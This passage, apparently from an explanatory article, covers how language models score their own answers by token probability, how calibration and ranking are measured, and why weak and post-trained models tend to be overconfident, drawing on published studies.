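# Why probability-based self-evaluation fails for overconfident weak models, and whether a stronger judge fixes it

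## What does it mean for a model to score its own answers by probability?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly using these probabilities to choose the next word, so the model's probability for each word it wrote can be recorded. Probability-based self-evaluation treats an answer as probably right if the model gave it a high probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, and nobody has to supply the correct answers.

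A model that is bad at the task can give its wrong answers as much probability as its right ones, and then the score no longer separates them. The usual remedy is to have a second, stronger model score the answers.

The generator is the model that wrote the answer, and a judge is any second model that scores it, by any method. "Weak" and "strong" refer to a model's accuracy on the task, which its parameter count only roughly predicts. A self-score is a score for an answer based on the generator's own probabilities. A confident error is a wrong answer to which the generator assigns high probability.

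### From the next token to a score for the whole answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To get these probabilities, the model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. (Calvin University's course notebook *Logits in Causal Language Models* covers this conversion.) The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

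For example, a generator asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "Charles", 0.3 to "Darwin" and 0.1 to "Alfred" as the first token. If the first token is "Charles", it assigns 0.9 to "Darwin" and 0.1 to "Robert" as the second. It writes "Charles Darwin". These numbers are invented, and the example omits the token that marks the end of an answer to keep the arithmetic short.

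The chain rule of probability says that the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners add logarithms instead. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the sequence log-probability is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}, x)$$

For "Charles Darwin", the natural log-probabilities of the two tokens sum to −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62. Dividing by the answer's length, $L = 2$, gives the length-averaged score, −0.31. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses both scores as baselines, and the two can rank the same answers differently.

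Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average:

$$\text{perplexity}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log p(y \mid x)\right)$$

Perplexity here is exp(0.31), or about 1.36. Its lowest possible value is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the token probabilities fall. One over the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.73, which some papers report as "token confidence". All of these length-averaged scores rank answers the same way, except that lower is better for perplexity, so the choice among them matters only when somebody wants to read the number itself. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses "perplexity" for the negative average log-probability, without the exponential. The formula also works with another model's probabilities, which makes cross-model perplexity possible.

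Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution was at each step, whichever token the model went on to pick:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. At the first step above the entropy is 0.90, because three names were in play. At the second it is 0.33. The mean token entropy of the answer is 0.61, and lower means more certain.

P(True) takes a different route. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first let the model answer, then show it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer", and ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. Nobody reads what the model writes next. The score is the probability it puts on the "True" option:

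$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, y, \text{the true-or-false question})$$

If the generator assigns a probability of 0.72 to "True", 0.18 to "False" and 0.10 to other tokens, P(True) is 0.72. Some researchers divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which gives 0.80.

That last choice can change a result. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed the calibration error of five small models from the probability of the answer label, both raw and normalised over the valid labels. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case normalising alone reduced the error from 0.891 to 0.066.

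A model's score for an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. Across five open models and four question sets, the mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The ranking of the answers also changed, so the prompt did more than rescale the scores. Results from papers that score answers after different prompts are therefore hard to compare.

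### Stated confidence is a different quantity

A model can also state its confidence in the text it generates, such as "90% sure". This stated confidence often disagrees with the token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured both on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, and found that mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B, which got 23% of the questions right, the calibration error was 0.625 using stated confidence and 0.085 using token probabilities. Judged only by its stated confidence, the model would seem wildly overconfident. On easier tests, the difference between the two errors was usually near zero or negative, so subtracting a constant would not correct for it.

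This matters because much of the literature on "overconfidence" measures only stated confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task it covers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from chat models without a reasoning stage were multiples of 5%, which suggests that the models were copying how people round numbers in writing more than reporting anything internal.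 *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the inflated figures to a small set of components that write out the confidence and are misaligned with the parts of the network that respond to facts.

The focus is partly practical. Stated confidence works on models whose token probabilities outsiders cannot see, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out. Ren and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their experiments because OpenAI's interface did not return token probabilities at the time.

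Stated confidence can still be useful. In Kim and Kang's experiments, it ranked answers better than token probabilities read after a bare question, but worse than token probabilities read after the original prompt. It is less stable, though. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to report its confidence gave different figures for responses with the same answer. Evidence about stated confidence can suggest what to look for in self-scores, but the self-scores still need to be measured directly.

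### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 80% of answers given 80% confidence are correct. It ranks well if right answers get better scores than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

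$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a better score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the mean of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

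Suppose a model gives 0.9 to every answer and is right 30% of the time. Its ECE is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is very high, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.3 lowers the ECE to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.5, so the scores still don't help identify which answers are wrong. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a badly calibrated score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

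| Confidence (30% of answers right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.95 for wrong ones | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1 |

The relabelled model also gets a lower (better) Brier score than the 0.25 it would get by assigning every answer a probability of 50%. It does this only by getting the base rate right, with no information about any particular question.

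Something close to this happens in practice. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Qwen and Jais, whose raw probabilities were overconfident in both languages. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, cut the ECE by 82% to 93%, to between 0.035 and 0.068. After scaling, Jais's confidence was near the base rate on almost every question, and its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.60.

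A correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats temperature scaling as such a correction, but this is strictly true only for questions with two answer options. With more options, changing the temperature can reverse the order of two questions if the probability not given to the top answer is spread differently in each, though it adds no new information about which answers are right.

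ECE also treats a score as a probability, which a perplexity or a log-probability is not. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) rescaled such scores to between 0 and 1 to compute ECE. Perplexity had the worst calibration of the ten methods they compared, with an ECE of 0.48, even though it ranked answers better than most of them. Much of that error may come from the rescaling, so AUROC is the safer metric for raw self-scores.

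### What the scores are for

Whether a system needs calibration or only ranking across questions depends on how it uses the scores. One common use is abstaining, where the system says that it does not know instead of giving its least certain answers. Ranking is enough if it always withholds the least certain fifth. If it should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%, it also needs calibration, because its probabilities have to match its actual error rates. The same applies to passing hard questions on to a larger model or a person. Ranking is enough if the system passes on a fixed number of questions, but it needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a referral.

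To pick the best of several samples, a score only has to rank the answers to one question correctly. Suppose the right and wrong answers to an easy question score 0.9 and 0.8, and those to a hard question score 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher both times, but the wrong answer to the easy question scores far above the right answer to the hard one, so the score would be a poor guide to when the model should abstain. Ren and colleagues saw this with Google's PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's picks were right 58.3% of the time when it chose among its own sampled answers by letter, and 59.1% of the time when it judged each sample separately with a yes-or-no question. Across questions, however, the letter scores had an AUROC of 0.53 and the yes-or-no scores had one of 0.74.

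Comparing whole models is the most demanding use of these scores, because the scores have to share a scale. If two models are perfectly calibrated, each one's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the more accurate model has the higher average. Without calibration, a weak model that averages 0.9 and is right 30% of the time will look better than one that averages 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This can happen even when each model ranks its own answers well. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that share a tokenizer.

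### Why probable text is not the same as true text

The generator that gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.54 also gave "Darwin" alone 0.3 and, assuming "Darwin" was certain to follow "Robert", gave "Charles Robert Darwin" 0.06. All three answers are right, so the model put a total probability of 0.9 on the correct author, but the score for the answer it wrote is only 0.54.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", leaving little for the listed option "Whirlpool bath". GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A." The same problem affects entropy-based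 scores. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that a naive calculation treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so a model that is sure of the fact but not the phrasing looks unsure of both. Lettered options and P(True) avoid most of this problem because the score depends on a single token with a fixed wording.

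Length also distorts the score. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers score low just because they are long. The standard fix is to average over tokens, but this can favor long answers too much. By total probability, "Darwin" (0.3) scores higher than "Charles Robert Darwin" (0.06). By geometric mean, the longer answer scores higher, 0.39 to 0.30, because its last token was certain. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same effect with the label "Business & Finance", whose final word is nearly certain given the first part.

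Vashurin and colleagues measured how length affects uncertainty scores for translations by Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Uncertainty rose with length when the score was summed and fell, more gently, when it was averaged. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so both trends were mostly unrelated to quality. In mathematics, the summed score's bias against long answers can help by accident, because harder problems need longer solutions and longer solutions are more often wrong. *TokUR* (2025) found that averaging made log-likelihood worse at spotting wrong solutions on three sets of maths problems, and that solution length alone was a competitive score. A rule of thumb in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) is to use raw probabilities for short answers and averaged ones for long answers. This is a reasonable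 default, but the maths results show that the better choice depends on the task.

Adjusting how the score is calculated can reduce both problems, but it helps less with fluent falsehoods. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and Jurafsky and Martin say that nothing in the basic procedure enforces that the text is true. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) breaks the probability of a string into the messages that could lie behind it and whether the string expresses them grammatically. Truth is not one of the terms and affects the probability only indirectly, to the extent that people write true things more often than false ones.

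That indirect link exists but is weak. Srey and colleagues scored ready-made true and false statements in eight languages. Sequence probability separated them with an average AUROC of 0.57, and perplexity reached 0.64. The link can reverse where people often write the false version. On TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.40 for PaLM-2's sequence log-probability, which means that its wrong answers tended to be more probable than its right ones. Averaging by length raised the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance level. If the generator in the Darwin example had learned the wrong name equally well, and had assigned a probability of 0.6 to "Alfred" and then 0.9 to "Wallace", its sequence log-probability would still be −0.62 and its perplexity 1.36.

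## Are weaker models more overconfident, and why?

Weak chat models are usually more overconfident than strong ones, mainly because they are about as confident but far less accurate. But a small base model, which has only learned to predict text, can be well calibrated even if it is often wrong. Most of the overconfidence seems to appear during post-training, which turns base models into chat models by teaching them to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

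### Stated confidence stays high when accuracy is low

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Jianru Shen tested eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model answered 1,271 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, giving a letter and a whole-number confidence rating for each. Shen first shuffled the answer options, because this version of TruthfulQA always listed the right answer first, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored perfectly.

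Median stated confidence never fell below 0.80, but accuracy varied widely, as the results for two of the families show:

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
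| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if a model is overconfident at every confidence level. For the three Gemma models on ARC, the sums are 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose closer to their average confidence, which hardly changed.

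*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy when post-trained models answered scientific questions at length. The models reported high confidence whether their answers were right or wrong.

Strong models can be badly overconfident too. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) asked eleven models to estimate statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, and to give a 95% interval for each. Those intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but no model's did so more than 44% of the time. The stronger model still did better within a family. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

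### Token probabilities depend on how the model was trained

The evidence on token probabilities is more mixed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities that base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters assigned to lettered answer options. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, ECE fell as the models grew, but accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across individual tasks.

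More recent results also conflict. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, scored responses to MMLU-Pro by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally better calibrated, though the gains diminished among the largest models. Across all 80 models in the study, high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. GPT-4.1, for example, was accurate but poorly calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error across 14 chat models answering multiple-choice questions.

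The best evidence that weakness alone does not cause overconfidence comes from base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This estimates an answer's total probability across all its wordings, so "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" count as one answer. The experiments covered models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. The small models were wrong more often, but their answers also varied more in meaning, which lowered their confidence by a similar amount.

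Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, but even among these, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what follows from the upper limit on confidence. Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model that is right 25% of the time can be overconfident by up to 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.10. Strong models therefore have lower ECE partly because they have less room to be overconfident.

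Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a four-option test that covers 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the token probabilities of all four options:

| Family | Smaller model, base | Smaller model, post-trained | Larger model, base | Larger model, post-trained |
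|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B and 30B) | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Before post-training, the smaller models were about as well calibrated as the larger ones. Post-training raised the ECE by 0.22 on average in the smaller models and by 0.10 in the larger ones. Six models is a small sample, but the increase was larger for the smaller model in all three families. A gap that appears only after post-training would explain why studies that include different kinds of models disagree about the effect of size.

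Scale alone may not improve calibration much over long passages of text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of the text a model generates with its log loss on human text, which is the average negative log-probability it gives to the words people wrote. The two are equal if the model is as uncertain as it should be. For prose, they estimated that this calibration error scales with an exponent of about −0.10, so a tenfold larger model would have only 21% less error. For code, the exponent was about −0.33, so a tenfold increase would roughly halve the error.

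This is only indirect evidence about overconfidence, because it doesn't measure whether answers are right. The base models' entropy was also too high, which means they were underconfident. Post-training lowered it, and in the largest models it ended up too low.

### Is the model weak or the test hard?

Low accuracy can come from a weak model or from difficult questions. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models the same obscure factual questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, GPT-4o was right 35% of the time and had an ECE of 0.45, while three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were right about 5% of the time and had ECEs of about 0.80. With the list, the small models were right about 45% of the time and their ECEs fell to about 0.37.

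The small models on the easier version of the test looked much like GPT-4o on the harder version. Across all six models and both versions, accuracy ranged from 5% to 73%, but accuracy plus ECE stayed between 0.77 and 0.86. This suggests that average confidence was nearly constant and accuracy determined most of the calibration error, regardless of what had lowered accuracy.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues varied the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. They gave eleven models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They checked these probabilities against official life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the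 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

Overconfidence also depended on the model. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5% on this task, close to the highest possible score of 56.8%, but their average confidence ranged from 49.8% to 79.8%. Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope near 1 means that confidence barely changes as questions get harder. The average slope was 0.17 for models that reason before answering and 0.73 for ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, two of the least capable models in the study, had the steepest slopes, at 0.996 and 0.941, which suggests that weak models adjust their confidence to difficulty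 the least.

Some researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Its plots show that weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimate their performance more than GPT-4o does, and that overconfidence is higher in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog.

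But the study's correlations do not support this conclusion. They compare accuracy with the difference between two kinds of confidence, while the claim is about the difference between confidence and accuracy. They are also positive, and the paper reports the same correlations and p-values for the six models as for the 37 languages. One of those p-values is about 2 in 100 million, which is impossible for a rank correlation of 0.775 across six models. The plots are therefore the main evidence.

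A more general objection is that regression to the mean alone can produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern. Suppose ten models each have a long-run accuracy of 60% and state a confidence of 60%. On a 20-question test, some will score 45% and others 75% by luck. The low scorers will look overconfident and the high scorers underconfident, even though every model is calibrated. More broadly, if confidence follows accuracy only loosely, the lowest scorers will tend to be the most overconfident. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect.

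Luck cannot explain Shen's results, because the smallest and largest Qwen models scored 58 percentage points apart, and with 1,271 questions the standard error of each score is only about one point. But the broader objection still applies. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if every model states a confidence of 0.9, the least accurate one must be the most overconfident. The results show that confidence responds too little to ability, but not that low ability inflates it. In either case, a weak model's confidence is too high to warn users adequately of its errors.

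### Choosing the most probable answer selects overestimates

Every probability a model gives to an answer contains some error. Choosing the answer with the highest probability tends to select one the model has overrated, because overrated answers are more likely to rank highest.

Suppose a model has no information about which of four options is correct and gives them random scores of 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03, which are typical values for four draws from a normal distribution. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.53, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.07. The model chooses the top option with a confidence of 0.53, but because the scores are random, it will be right only 25% of the time. The four probabilities average 0.25, which matches this accuracy, but the model is overconfident because its confidence is the largest of the four.

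Now suppose the model has learned the right answer, which adds 3 to that option's score. With the same random scores as before, it always chooses the right option but gives it an average probability of 0.80, so it is underconfident. Together, the two cases reproduce the hard-easy effect with the same amount of random error in each.

Choosing the top answer doesn't cause overconfidence if the probabilities are calibrated. A model that had no information about the answer and gave each of four options a probability of 0.25 would be right 25% of the time, which matches its confidence. Training pushes base models toward calibration because it penalizes log loss. In the example, the average log loss is 1.39 with equal probabilities and 1.66 with the random scores, so training favors removing the random differences.

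If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. To explain calibration, they argue that ordinary training finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

This works only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a maths problem that takes several steps. As the theory predicts, base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were poorly calibrated, though they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Their most common answer was usually right, but it made up too small a share of the samples.

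### Post-training sharpens the probabilities

Doubling the four random scores raises the top probability from 0.53 to 0.76. The order of the options is the same, so accuracy is still 25%. Log loss would rise from 1.66 to 2.34, but a training method that only rewards the chosen answer would not penalize the change. The effect depends on what the model has learned:

| What the model has learned | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average confidence after doubling the scores |
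|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| The right answer | 100% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One particular wrong answer | 0% | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Sharpening brings confidence closer to accuracy in the more accurate model but moves it further away in the less accurate one. This may be why post-training worsened calibration more in the smaller models in the MMLU comparison.

Kadavath and colleagues found evidence of sharpening in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. These models seemed very poorly calibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three tests. A single constant would probably not have worked on all three if the training had scrambled the probabilities instead of sharpening them.

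The type of post-training also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and that second version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because imitation uses the same log loss as base training.

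But imitation can also cause overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made several open models visibly overconfident on MMLU. Using label smoothing while training models on example answers reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. Label smoothing sets the target probability for each correct token slightly below 1, which discourages extreme confidence.

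In the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, including the effect of using the chat format, but ECE rose by about 16 points. Calibration also worsened for P(True), where they asked about each of the four options in turn. The ECE of P(True) rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.65 in the chat model for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.19 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B.

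Tao and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen3 family, where post-training improved both calibration and ranking. The MMLU comparison also included Qwen3 models, so the difference probably comes from how confidence was measured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters given immediately, while Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning and averaged over the tokens of the whole response. If base models are underconfident when they reason, as Nakkiran and colleagues found on maths problems, sharpening could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. None of these studies directly tested that explanation, so it is safer to limit the claim that post-training harms calibration to short, direct answers.

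### Common misconceptions make wrong answers look right

A model that knows nothing should spread its guesses across the options, while one that has learned a popular falsehood will keep choosing the same wrong answer. In the table above, adding 3 to the score of one wrong option gives that option an average probability of 0.80, the same as the right answer receives from a model that knows it. A self-score therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the answer or has learned a falsehood, as with the wrong author in the Darwin example.

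In Chhikara's example of this kind of error, a model was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence. The right answer was Michio Sugeno. Rosenblatt was a pioneer of neural networks and Hinton is the field's most famous researcher, so their names probably often appear near each other in the training data. A model that has not learned the fact can answer from that association.

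Shen found that Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, when random guessing would have given about 26%. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, and Shen takes this result as confirmation that they actively mislead weak models. The evidence is thin, since the difference is only about two standard errors and the other two models with about a billion parameters scored closer to chance.

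Somewhat larger models give a better indication. Gemma3-4B's accuracy was 72.6% on ARC and 41.2% on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy plus ECE was 0.95 on both, so its confidence apparently did not fall with its accuracy. This would also happen if TruthfulQA were simply harder. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the errors fall on the same options.

More capable models can have the same problem, as PaLM-2's results on the same questions showed, but they are more likely to have learned the correction along with the misconception. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could be well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they saw all the options first, and that accuracy in this format did not decline as models got larger.

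### Models give more confidence to answers labelled as their own

P(True) and stated confidence both require a model to assess an answer after writing it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this assessment depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put each of the four options to an MMLU question either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. The options were the same in both cases, so any difference in its ratings could not come from the model writing better answers than the user.

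All six models were more confident on average when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Calibration was also worse, and the ECE of P(True) was 0.098 higher on average. The effect also appeared on maths problems, TruthfulQA and open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 showed it too, and its P(True) was 7.6 points higher for answers labelled as its own.

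When bias was measured with P(True), the smaller model in both the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families favored its own answers more. The bias was 31 points in Gemma 3 4B and 16 in the 27B version, and 16 points in Qwen3 4B and 7 in the 30B version. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the larger model in each family had the larger bias, so the results do not establish that weak models always favor their own answers more.

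The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since in at least one pair of prompts, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

In ordinary use, a model also has to assess an answer it already found plausible enough to write, a difficulty that this experiment removed. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. They suggest this is because a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it considers right and wrong.

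One way to reduce the own-answer bias is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining or second model, and it brought some post-trained models close to the calibration of their base versions, but it does not remove the overconfidence completely. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and still between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

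## How well can a small model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Most recent models with 3 to 9 billion parameters can tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, but far from perfectly. They typically give a random right answer a higher self-score than a random wrong one about 60% to 80% of the time. Results for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters range from good to worse than guessing. Even when a model ranks its answers fairly well, some of those it is surest of can be wrong.

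### Early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had their base models, of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, judge their own sampled answers using P(True). The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, fill-in-the-blank passages, grade-school maths problems and programming.

Larger models almost always judged their own answers better. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy, and the increase grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them.

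The models also did better when they saw several of their own samples before judging one. For a question about the third US president, the prompt might list "James Monroe", "Thomas Jefferson" twice, "John Adams" and "George Washington", then ask whether "James Monroe" was right. Seeing the samples helped considerably with short answers but less with programs and worked maths solutions.

Kadavath and colleagues considered it harder for a model to judge its own answers than answers written by people, because "models tend to find their own samples more plausible". Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did little to raise AUROC.

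The paper also tests two scores that don't require asking the model a true-or-false question. The first, the average log-probability of an answer, separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat. The second was the entropy of 200 sampled answers to the same question, the idea being that a model gives varied answers when it is guessing. On programming tasks, this second score got worse as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

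A year later, Ren and colleagues got less encouraging results on free-form answers to TruthfulQA. GPT-3's sequence log-probability had an AUROC of 0.41, about as bad as PaLM-2's, and averaging by length raised the AUROC only to 0.42.

GPT-3 was worse than PaLM-2 at judging its own answers, even though it was more accurate on this test. The yes-or-no question that worked well for PaLM-2 raised GPT-3's AUROC only to 0.48.

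PaLM-2's letter scores were near chance partly because of the question format. If all four sampled answers are wrong, the model still has to pick one, and if several are right, they split the probability. Adding "None of the above" as a fifth option, and treating a low probability for it as a sign of confidence, raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.73 with almost no change in accuracy.

### Token probabilities in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters

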